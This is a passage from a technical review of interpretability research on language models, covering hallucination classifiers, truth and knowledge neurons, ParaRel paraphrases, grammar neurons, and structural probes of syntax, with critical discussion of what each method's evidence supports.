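Part of this result follows from how the groups are defined. A verdict can change only if the probability crosses the classifier's threshold, so the question-anchored group was bound to show larger shifts. Splitting a smooth range of dependence in two would also produce groups with different averages. The other group's very small shifts are more informative, because its probabilities could have moved a long way without crossing the threshold. Luo and colleagues also found two peaks, rather than a smooth range, when they used gradients to estimate how much the classifier's result depended on attention from question to answer in TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

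Two further interventions test the same grouping in other ways:

- Luo and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. The old answer should now be wrong, and the classifier changed its verdict much more often on question-anchored items.
- They removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The classifier's probabilities changed substantially for question-anchored items and stayed nearly the same for the rest.

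The second result suggests that the answer alone contains enough evidence, but an answer can repeat the question. The full answer about Columbia later mentions the South Carolina State House, so a classifier that reads its last token could still have access to the subject. Repetition can't fully explain the result, because the results were similar when the classifier read the last token of the key answer, which comes before that phrase.

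Question-anchored items had more accurate answers and, on PopQA, more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the flow from question to answer when it has learned the fact and on patterns in its own answer when it has not. Alternatively, knockout may make the classifier label almost any answer as hallucinated. The verdicts that change would then mostly be those that began as "correct", and these answers would be more accurate and concern better-known subjects. Comparing only answers that began with the same verdict would help separate the two explanations.

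A second classifier could predict an item's group from the model's unaltered activations. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, ranged from 75.1% for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA to 92.7% for Llama-3-70B on PopQA. Random guessing would give 50%. Luo and colleagues call this self-awareness, but it shows only that the activations contain the information. If the less interesting explanation is right, the second classifier may largely be learning to reproduce the first one's output.

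The grouping can improve hallucination detection. Luo and colleagues trained a separate truthfulness classifier for each group and weighted the classifiers' outputs by the predicted group. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUC from 88.7% to 92.1% on PopQA and from 70.2% to 74.6% on Natural Questions. Combining two ordinary classifiers gave only 89.1% and 71.2%, so most of the gain came from the grouping.

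These results don't locate the components that recall a fact. Causal tracing measures the probability that the model says "Seattle". Here the model has already answered, and the researchers measure the prediction of a classifier they added. An intervention can reverse that prediction without showing how the model arrived at "Columbia". The classifier also works on false answers, where the model has recalled no correct fact. Knockout covers every layer up to the classifier's, so it identifies a route between groups of tokens, not the layer where recall happens.

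### Turning questions into multiple choice

Questions are much easier to trace when they are multiple choice, because the answer is a single letter, the other letters supply wrong answers, and it doesn't matter how many names the right answer has. But the model also has to match its answer to a letter, and a circuit may capture this matching instead of the recall.

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. The questions each have four options and come from ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and from nine subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In one MMLU question, the model must choose the true statement about a type-Ia supernova. The first option, "This type occurs in binary systems", is correct, so the model should answer "A".

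There are at least two ways to corrupt this prompt. Wu and Barez report that the MIB benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, changes the option labels from letters to numbers. The question and options stay the same, so the answer is still binary systems, but the correct output is now "1". Wu and Barez instead keep the options and their letters and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", which removes the information that the question is about supernovae.

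Suppose, using invented numbers, that the logit of "A" exceeds the average logit of the other letters by 4 on the clean prompt and by 0 when the labels are numbers. One component recalls the fact about supernovae. It does the same thing in both runs, so copying its clean activation into the corrupted run leaves the difference at 0, a recovery of 0. Another component passes on the label of the chosen option, and copying its clean activation raises the difference to 3, a recovery of 0.75. The resulting circuit would include the component that handles the label and leave out the one that recalls the fact.

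With the question replaced, the difference might be 1, because the model can use only the options. Copying the fact component's activation could then raise it to 2.5, a recovery of (2.5 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.5. The label component could still score well, since it may carry a different letter in the two runs. Replacing the question therefore allows the circuit to include recall but does not exclude label matching. Wu and Barez argue their point about the benchmark from how the prompts work and do not measure the difference between the two circuits.

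A model can also do well without the question. On one MMLU marketing item, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the correct option a probability 0.17 above the average of the others with the question, and 0.39 above it without. The usual faithfulness formula then divides by a negative number. It gave one circuit a score of 1.32, although that circuit's own margin was only 0.09. Wu and Barez therefore use a different score:

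1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |full model − corrupted prompt|, 1)

The score ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises a circuit equally for falling short of the full model and for exceeding it. On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges (1.3%) averaged about 0.6. For each question, Wu and Barez built ten circuits, one from the original wording and nine from paraphrases, and kept the one that scored best on that same question. This favours high scores, and a single question leaves no held-out items to check the choice. Luck does not fully explain the results, though, because on the astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

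### "Truth neurons" on a two-choice TriviaQA

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, used multiple-choice questions to look for neurons that encode truthfulness in general. They started with TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to get models to repeat falsehoods, and gave the model one true and one false answer to each, labelled A and B in random order. Using gradients, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right letter and of the wrong one. They kept neurons, in both attention and MLP layers, that favoured the right letter and stood out on at least 40% of the questions. They selected neurons on half of the questions and tested them for statistical significance on the other half.

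To see whether these neurons mattered elsewhere, Li and colleagues set the neurons' activations to zero and tested the models on TriviaQA. They used a subset checked by human annotators and had GPT-4.1 write a plausible false answer to each question, so chance accuracy was 50%.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | TriviaQA accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
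| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 58.6 | 55.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 70.2 | 62.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 63.4 | 52.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 59.1 | 49.9 |

Accuracy fell in all six models, but by only 0.6 percentage points in two of them. The larger drops show that neurons chosen on one corpus can affect accuracy on another, but they do not show that the neurons encode truth, because the model chooses between A and B in both tests. The selection would exclude a neuron that always favours A, since the order of the answers is random. But Li and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, so a neuron that passes on whichever letter the model has chosen would always favour the right one. The selection would keep that neuron, and suppressing it would hurt accuracy on any two-choice test.

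The results for one model, OLMo-2-7B, fit this concern. Its accuracy on four-option MMLU questions fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected by chance, but its TriviaQA accuracy hardly changed. A general mechanism for truth should have affected both.

As a control on TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues suppressed the same number of random neurons, which changed accuracy by less than a point, while suppressing the truth neurons lowered it by between 1.4 and 18.8 points. But they report no such control for TriviaQA, and random neurons are a weak comparison for neurons chosen for their large effects. They also adjusted the selection threshold by hand for each model until suppression made a noticeable difference without stopping the model from following instructions, so they chose the neurons partly because suppressing them lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA. Asking the TriviaQA questions without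 options, before and after suppression, would be a better test of whether the neurons matter for recall.

### What popularity counts can separate

PopQA's page views help separate recall from guessing. If a model has to recall who directed a film, it should do better on films that people write about often. Mallen and colleagues found this pattern for directors. Across relations, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model they tested and 0.1 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects.

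For "In what country is [subject]?", accuracy was high and did not rise with page views. A place name often reveals the country, so the model can answer without knowing the place. Sport questions also had high accuracy and a weak correlation with page views. Names also give clues to nationality, and for colours the models often answered "red", the most common answer. Page views are therefore useful for comparing relations, and a researcher looking for recall would do better to trace questions about directors than about countries.

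Page views are much less useful for deciding whether one particular answer is a guess. A correlation of 0.4 leaves many exceptions, and a model can guess the country of a famous town as easily as that of an obscure one. Page views also change over time and measure interest in the subject rather than the fact. Millions of people may read about an actor without many learning who the actor's father is. Researchers therefore need shortcut checks like PRISM's as well as page views.

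Popularity can confound localisation. Rare names tend to split into more tokens than common ones, so the model may need more attention in early layers to combine them. If popular and obscure subjects produce different traces, the difference could come from processing the name rather than recalling the fact. Comparing subjects whose names have the same number of tokens would partly control for this, though common names would still have appeared more often in the training data.

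## ParaRel: paraphrased fact prompts and knowledge neurons

A single prompt cannot show whether a component responds to a fact or to the words of the prompt. ParaRel, the source of CounterFact's templates, gives several wordings for each fact. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to test whether models answer consistently. Other researchers then used the paraphrases to search for individual neurons that carry facts.

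### Several wordings for each fact

ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 templates per relation. The templates for the network that first showed a television series include "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]". Elazar and colleagues started with one existing template per relation, added correct paraphrases from an automatically built collection and from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote the rest themselves.

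ParaRel's consistency score is the share of template pairs for which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong. BERT-base, an older kind of transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, scored only 58.5%, even though it could choose only from answers that occur with the relation. It answered the original template correctly for 45.8% of facts, but answered every template correctly for only 27.0%. The larger BERT completed "Nissan Livina Geniss is produced by" with "Nissan", but answered "Renault" when "created" replaced "produced". Researchers who treat paraphrases as interchangeable are therefore assuming a consistency that the model's answers often lack.

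### Attributing an answer to neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express a particular fact in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. One of their prompts is "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank. For each neuron, let w be its normal activation at the blank, and let P(v) be the probability of "Dublin" when the researcher sets that activation to v. The neuron's attribution score is

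Attr = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the changes in probability along the way. This technique is called integrated gradients. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Because the formula varies one neuron and holds everything else fixed, the exact integral equals P(w) − P(0), which is how much the probability of "Dublin" drops when that neuron alone is set to zero. The score therefore measures the same thing as zero ablation and has the same weakness.

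Dai and colleagues then used the paraphrases to filter the neurons. For each wording, they selected neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score, then kept only those that recurred in a large share of the wordings, starting at 70%. They reasoned that neurons tied to syntax or particular words would change from one wording to another, while neurons for the fact would recur. For each relation, they adjusted the 70% threshold until the average number of neurons per fact was between 2 and 5. The final average of 4.13 therefore largely reflects this procedure and is weak evidence that a fact occupies about four neurons.

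The filter also can't remove anything that all the wordings share. Every prompt about Ireland's capital has the same answer, so a neuron that favours the word "Dublin" in any context, or city names in general, would pass.

### The original results in BERT

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons by activation alone, suppressing them lowered the probability by only 1.47%, which suggests that the attribution scores had found neurons that influence the answer.

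The neurons were also fairly specific. On average, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. On web text, the neurons were more active when a passage contained both the subject and the answer (0.485 on average) than when it contained only the subject (0.019). But Dai and colleagues blanked out the answer in the first kind of passage and random words in the second, so a neuron that favours city names would show the same difference without holding any fact about the subject.

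Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found the decisive MLP blocks in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject. The two results do not directly conflict, because Dai and colleagues measured neurons only at the blank, where the last layers prepare the output, and so could not have found a site at the subject.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also reports an attempt to change facts by editing the neurons. The edit subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the embedding of the new answer. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for edits to random neurons. This shows that the chosen neurons are active when BERT predicts the answer and can influence it. It is weaker evidence that they held the old fact, because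 the edit writes the new answer directly into the output of any neuron it changes.

### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the search on agreement between determiners and nouns, which is a matter of grammar rather than fact. They took sentences from BLiMP, a corpus of minimal pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. In one pair, "Carl cures those horses" is correct and "Carl cures that horses" is not. BERT had to fill in the determiner ("those" in this example). Instead of paraphrases, they used 1,000 different sentences for each of 283 determiner–noun pairs.

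One neuron in layer 9 (counting from 0) passed the filter for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". A neuron in layer 10 passed it for most singular pairs and no plural ones. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and of words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several". It made most singular determiners more likely. Suppressing the singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect.

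To compare grammar with ParaRel's facts, Niu and colleagues measured how similar the pattern of attribution scores was from one prompt to the next. They scaled each of n patterns to length 1, placed them side by side in a matrix and computed

R² = (σ² − 1) / (n − 1)

where σ is the matrix's largest singular value. The result is 1 if all the patterns point the same way and 0 if they are all at right angles. Unlike the number of neurons, it does not depend on an adjustable threshold. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the different sets of agreement sentences and across the ParaRel relations.

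| Model | Determiner–noun agreement | ParaRel facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

In BERT, agreement scores fall well within the range of scores for facts, and Niu and colleagues found the neurons for both in the top layers. In GPT-2, every set of agreement sentences scores below every factual relation. GPT-2 and Llama 2 read only from left to right, so they had to predict the noun instead of the determiner, but this does not explain GPT-2's low scores, since BERT scored just as high on the noun sentences. The claim that grammar localises as well as facts do is therefore sound for BERT, but doubtful as a general rule.

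Even in BERT, the result of one neuron per grammatical number depends on which word the model predicts. When the model had to predict the noun in sentences such as "Craig explored that grocery store", Niu and colleagues list more than 20 neurons for each number. Four determiners can share a neuron more easily than hundreds of nouns can, which suggests that the method finds neurons tied to particular output words.

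### Shifting a probability and changing an answer

Suppressing the number neurons rarely changed BERT's choice of determiner. BERT chose the correct one in 100% of the pairs before the intervention and in 94.8% after it. On three related sets of sentences, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

A large shift in probability can leave BERT's answer unchanged, as an example with invented numbers shows. In "Carl cures ___ horses", suppose BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.60 and "that" a probability of 0.02, and suppressing the plural neuron changes these to 0.42 and 0.04. "Those" loses 30% of its probability and the probability of "that" doubles, but "those" is still 10.5 times as likely, down from 30 times. In another sentence, "those" might start at 0.30 and "that" at 0.25, a ratio of 1.2. Reducing this ratio by the same factor, about 2.9, would bring it to about 0.4, and BERT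 would choose "that".

The number of changed answers depends on both the neuron's influence and how far ahead the right answer was. A model that starts with perfect accuracy probably has wide margins, so suppressing a neuron that contributes substantially to grammatical number can still change few answers. For the same reason, we cannot tell from Dai and colleagues' average fall of 29% in the correct answer's probability how often BERT stopped answering "Dublin".

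Niu and colleagues also cite factual-edit results from *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of editing methods. It applied the knowledge-neuron method to two larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J, using facts from CounterFact and from ZsRE, a question-answering corpus. An edit counted as reliable if the new answer became the model's top choice.

| Model | Corpus | Reliable edits (%) |
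|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | ZsRE | 22.51 |
| T5-XL | CounterFact | 47.86 |
| GPT-J | ZsRE | 11.34 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 1.66 |

The test for these edits is harder than the one in the grammar experiment, because the new answer must rank above every other word, not just one alternative. The edits are also meant to install an answer, while suppression only weakens one, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

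Niu and colleagues consider these rates too low to support the idea that the neurons store knowledge. The rates count against the claim that a handful of neurons controls a fact. They do not rule out storage elsewhere in the MLP blocks, because ROME changes a whole MLP matrix, and over 99% of its edits to GPT-J were reliable on both corpora. High rates would not have proved storage either, as Hase and colleagues' results for ROME showed.

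### Token patterns or a method that cannot tell

Niu and colleagues conclude from these results that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and suggest that one mechanism may handle both facts and grammar. Their best evidence is the word "scattered". Suppressing the plural neuron made this word less likely, although it occurs more often with plurals but is also grammatical before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron's effect therefore seems to reflect, at least in part, which words tend to appear together rather than a rule of agreement.

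They find similar limits in ROME. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They argue that a model that had learned the new fact would also complete it in reverse. This test is demanding because the edit didn't specify that Rome was no longer Italy's capital. In their fairer test with synonyms, an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache had no effect when the prompt said "tooth pain".

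The evidence for a shared mechanism is much weaker. The attribution score measures how much a neuron at the blank raises the probability of the right word. Neurons that promote "those" and neurons that promote "Dublin" can therefore both score well, even if the earlier computations that selected those words were different. Both kinds will tend to appear in the top layers when measured at the blank. Two groups of neurons can also have the same layers and the same R² without sharing any neurons. A more direct test would suppress the neurons found for facts and measure agreement, then do the reverse. There is some evidence for separate groups. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) cites work by Yu and Ananiadou that attributes relational, commonsense and linguistic knowledge to distinct groups of neurons.

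A small replication suggests that the method can pick out the same neurons for facts and grammar. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the attribution score to 20 factual prompts in layer 11 only and found eight neurons that ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Four of the eight have the same numbers as layer-11 neurons that Niu and colleagues list for grammar in GPT-2, three under masculine pronouns such as "himself" and one under singular verbs. Four matches among 3,072 neurons are very unlikely to be chance, so both lists probably describe the same model.

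Neurons that matter for all of "Paris", "Jupiter" and "himself" are poor candidates for storing a fact. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons route information and push the model towards function words such as "the". This increase in probability is odd, because a positive attribution score means zeroing that neuron alone lowers the probability. Either the neurons interact strongly or the replication computed or ranked the scores differently.

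Dai and colleagues' filter keeps neurons that recur across paraphrases of a fact, so it would not have removed neurons that respond to nearly every prompt. Excluding those requires comparing different facts. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, so this flaw does not explain the original results. It is still a reason to repeat the comparison whenever someone applies the method to a new model.

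### Neurons for a fact or for a wording

Dai and colleagues claimed less than the name "knowledge neurons" suggests. They called their editing experiments a proof of concept and expected some relations to need more neurons. Researchers still use their method when they only need to find neurons that influence the output. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to find neurons related to social bias and strengthens them to make a model less biased.

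Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, offer a partial defence, keeping the idea that MLP neurons store facts but dropping the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of neurons. In their view, the neurons depend on the query's wording, and attention selects which ones to use. They used three attribution methods to find neurons for ParaRel prompts. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for any wording. All three methods placed 42% of facts below the chosen threshold in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B.

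The percentages depend on the threshold, but an erasure experiment supports them. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights corresponding to the neurons found for one wording. For the low-scoring facts in Llama 3 8B, this had a success score of 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on the others to 0.40 but also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

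This defence gives up much of what made knowledge neurons attractive. If most facts in a newer model have different neurons for different wordings, a filter that keeps only recurring neurons discards many that help produce the answer. The defence also narrows the disagreement between the two sides. A neuron that responds to one wording and promotes "Dublin" could be part of a fact stored in several places, as Chen and colleagues propose, or part of a token pattern, as Niu and colleagues describe. Suppressing it would lower the probability of "Dublin" in either case.

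## The Penn Treebank: syntax read out by trained classifiers

The neurons that Niu and colleagues found for agreement promote particular word forms, such as "those". To choose the right form, a model also has to identify which words belong together. Researchers study this with a treebank, a corpus that includes a diagram of each sentence's grammatical structure. For English, they mostly use the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank. These sentences don't come in minimal pairs, so researchers train probing classifiers to read the structure from a model's activations.

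### A sentence as a tree

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, give the example "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on another word, its parent. Here the root is the verb "aggravate". Its subject "prints" and its object "Nina" depend on it, "The" and "vase" depend on "prints", and "of" and "every" depend on "vase". Six edges therefore join the seven words.

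The distance between two words in the tree is the number of edges on the path between them. "Vase" comes right before "aggravate" but is two edges away from it. "Prints" is four words back but only one edge away, so a model that matched the verb to the closest noun in the tree would correctly choose "aggravate" over "aggravates".

The tree is partly a matter of convention. This one follows Universal Dependencies, which *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?* (2023) describes as covering nearly 200 treebanks in over 100 languages. In the older Stanford Dependencies, "vase" depends on "of" and "of" depends on "prints", which puts "vase" three edges from the verb. A classifier's score measures agreement with one such scheme, but a model could represent the sentence well in another way.

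### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probing classifier for whole trees, which they call a structural probe. It takes the vectors that one layer of the language model produces for the words of a sentence, and multiplies each by the same matrix B. The squared distance between words i and j is then

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

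where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' vectors. The language model stays fixed, and training adjusts only B, to make these squared distances match the distances in the tree. For a sentence of n words, it minimises

(1/n²) Σ |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)²|

summed over all pairs of words and then over all sentences. In the example, training pushes the squared distance between "prints" and "aggravate" towards 1 and the one between "vase" and "aggravate" towards 2. Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every edge is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of edges between them.

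To score the classifier on new sentences, Hewitt and Manning connect the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the correct edges that this tree contains, ignoring punctuation. If the classifier connected "aggravate" to "vase" instead of "prints" and got the rest right, it would score 5/6, or 83%.

The best layer of BERT-base, layer 7 of 12, scored 79.8%, and the best layer of the larger BERT, layer 15 of 24, scored 82.5%. Joining each word to its neighbours scored 48.9%. Accuracy stopped improving once B mapped BERT's vectors, which have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, to 64 or 128 dimensions, so the information about trees takes up a fairly small part of the space.

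### Attention heads in BERT

*A Structural Probe* locates syntax in layers. In the same year, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, searched BERT-base's 144 attention heads for individual grammatical relations. For each word, they found the other word a head attended to most and checked whether the treebank linked the two. They compared the best head for each relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

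| Relation | Best attention head (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("every vase") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads are specialised, but no single head covers syntax as a whole. A probing classifier that combined the attention of all the heads with information about the words scored 77% on complete trees. An edge counted as correct only if its direction was also right, so this score is not directly comparable with Hewitt and Manning's.

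Even the specialised heads respond to more than grammar. McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, compared sentences with the same structure, such as "The artist by the window painted a landscape" and "The window by the artist painted a landscape". In BERT's head for subjects, "window" directed less attention to "painted" than "artist" did when each was the subject. The same was true when each word came after "by the", where neither is the subject. Implausible sentences significantly reduced attention for four of the six relations they tested in BERT. They found similar effects in GPT-2 and Llama 2.

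Treebank sentences are mostly plausible, so a search based on them could favour heads that respond to meaning as well as structure. McGee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with equal numbers of plausible and implausible sentences and got similar results. "Syntactic head" is a reasonable name for what these heads mostly do, but researchers could not have determined how much meaning affects them from the treebank alone. Attention weights show only where a head takes information from, and neither study tested whether disabling the heads harms the model's grammar.

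### What else the classifier could learn

The usual objection to probing classifiers is that they could learn the task during training. A classifier is trained on tens of thousands of parsed sentences and may learn to build trees from information that the language model never uses as a tree. It might also rely on the words themselves. "Every" nearly always depends on a noun shortly after it, so a classifier that recognises the word can guess its parent without any representation of the particular sentence.

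Hewitt and Manning addressed this by training the same classifier on weaker representations. They used word vectors from ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer, taken before the model combines them with context. The classifier scored 26.8% on these vectors, and 59.8% when they first passed the vectors through a network with random weights. The second score is high for a network that has learned nothing about language, although many of the trees were close to a simple chain of neighbouring words. So 59.8% is a better baseline than zero for judging BERT-base's 79.8%.

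A control task tests how well a classifier can memorise. In the version that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so a classifier can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear classifiers tend to have high selectivity, which is one reason researchers prefer them to larger networks that might recover more syntax trees but can also memorise more.

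Another control replaces the content words in the test sentences with invented ones but keeps the grammatical endings, as in "The plonds of every vusp glimmate Nina". These are called Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. A classifier that reads structure alone should do as well on them as on ordinary text. McGee and colleagues cite two studies in which the trees were worse, which suggests that classifiers, or the representations they read, depend partly on the words. They also point out that the invented words are new to the language model, so it may process the sentences less well. A lower score therefore does not prove that the classifier was using word identity as a shortcut.

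### Classifier scores and grammar in 32 models

These controls test whether the tree is in the activations. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether models whose trees are easier to read out are also better at grammar. They studied 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 that process text from left to right, including GPT-2 and Llama, 7 that process it in both directions, like BERT, and 4 T5 models, which combine the two designs.

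They trained three kinds of classifier on 39,831 Penn Treebank sentences, using trees from an automatic parser. The first was the structural probe. The second, the orthogonal probe, rotates the vectors and rescales each coordinate instead of applying an unrestricted matrix. The third predicts each word's parent, so it must get the direction of the edge right. To reduce the influence of word identity, they subtracted each word's initial embedding from its later vectors. They chose each model's best layer by score on 2,416 test sentences, but reused the structural probe's layer for the orthogonal probe.

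The measure of grammar was accuracy on BLiMP, whose minimal pairs come in 67 sets of 1,000. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues applied the classifiers to the grammatical sentences and fitted a regression with one data point per model:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × classifier score + error

The slope β₁ is the expected difference in accuracy between two models whose classifier scores differ by 1. With a slope of 0.133, for example, a model whose UUAS is 10 percentage points higher should have an accuracy about 1.3 points higher.

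A positive slope could arise simply because a better model has better representations of everything. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control classifier on a task without syntax, predicting how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. To check that the classifier also ignored context, they gave it the same word in ten different sentences, and its output hardly varied. If the control predicted grammatical accuracy as well as the syntactic classifiers did, the syntactic classifiers' success would not be evidence about trees.

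| Classifier | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Parent of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the parent classifier's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

Adjusted R² is the share of variation explained, minus a small penalty that can take it below zero. None of the syntactic classifiers had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. The only significant result came from a control, and one significant result in five tests is weak evidence.

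Agarwal and colleagues also analyzed BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately. For subject–verb agreement, which should depend heavily on knowing the subject, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and far from significant. Only anaphor agreement (matching words like "himself" to the right noun) had a significant relationship, with an adjusted R² of 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the orthogonal one. The researchers suspect that this relationship is spurious, because the control classifier predicted accuracy on irregular word forms to a similar degree (adjusted R² of 0.299).

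The comparison is inconclusive. Irregular forms depend on knowledge of individual words, so a classifier for word-level information could be genuinely related to them. The control did not predict anaphor agreement, and the syntactic relationship remained significant when the regression included the control. However, the structural and orthogonal probes are so similar that they hardly count as two confirmations, and the parent classifier showed no such relationship.

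### From many models to one

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that how well a probe can read out syntax "*does not* at all predict" performance on BLiMP, but their regression doesn't support so strong a claim. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With only 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the true relationship could be absent or moderately strong. Many of the models are also closely related, which makes the effective sample size even smaller.

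A null result across models is even weaker evidence about whether any one model uses its trees. If every model in the study relied on its trees for agreement, and all the trees were good enough, differences in BLiMP accuracy would come from something else, such as vocabulary or the amount of training, and the correlation would be zero. One model's trees might also be easier for the classifier to read only because their encoding is closer to linear. A strong correlation, likewise, could arise without any model using its trees. The null result does show that a high UUAS is no substitute for testing a model's grammar.

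Two of Agarwal and colleagues' other tests address the question more directly by comparing sentences within each model. In one, they took four difficult sets of BLiMP pairs and checked whether the structural probe found the edge that matters, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". If the model relies on that edge, it should tend to get the pair right when the probe finds the edge. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. Unrelated outcomes would often match at about this rate. For example, if the probe finds the edge in 60% of sentences and the model gets 60% of pairs right, the outcomes would match 52% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

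The other test compared UUAS between the pairs a model got right and those it got wrong. At least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right in only 8 of the 67 sets. These results fit less well with the idea that models use the trees the classifier reads. But the classifier reads only one layer, and its errors may differ from the model's. The model could represent a missing edge in another layer or in a form the classifier cannot read.

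### Refitting the classifier after an ablation

The obvious next step is to remove what the classifier reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For a classifier that reads a property along one direction w, a vector of length 1, the usual ablation removes that direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that ablating a property often leaves it in place, so two conclusions that researchers draw from ablations don't follow: that the model needed the property if accuracy falls, and that it ignored the property if accuracy doesn't fall.

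To see why, suppose an activation has two coordinates that both store y, which indicates whether the subject is plural, and the classifier reads the first. Ablating that coordinate changes (y, y) to (0, y). The old classifier fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the rest of the model uses the first coordinate, the model's accuracy falls even though the activation still contains y. If it uses the second, accuracy stays the same even though the model depends completely on y.

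The refitting test trains a new classifier on the ablated activations. If that classifier can still predict the property, the ablation has not removed it. Jiang ran this test on small networks trained to track the depth of nested brackets, the parity of a string of bits, or the result of a series of permutations. After Jiang removed one direction, the new classifier's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

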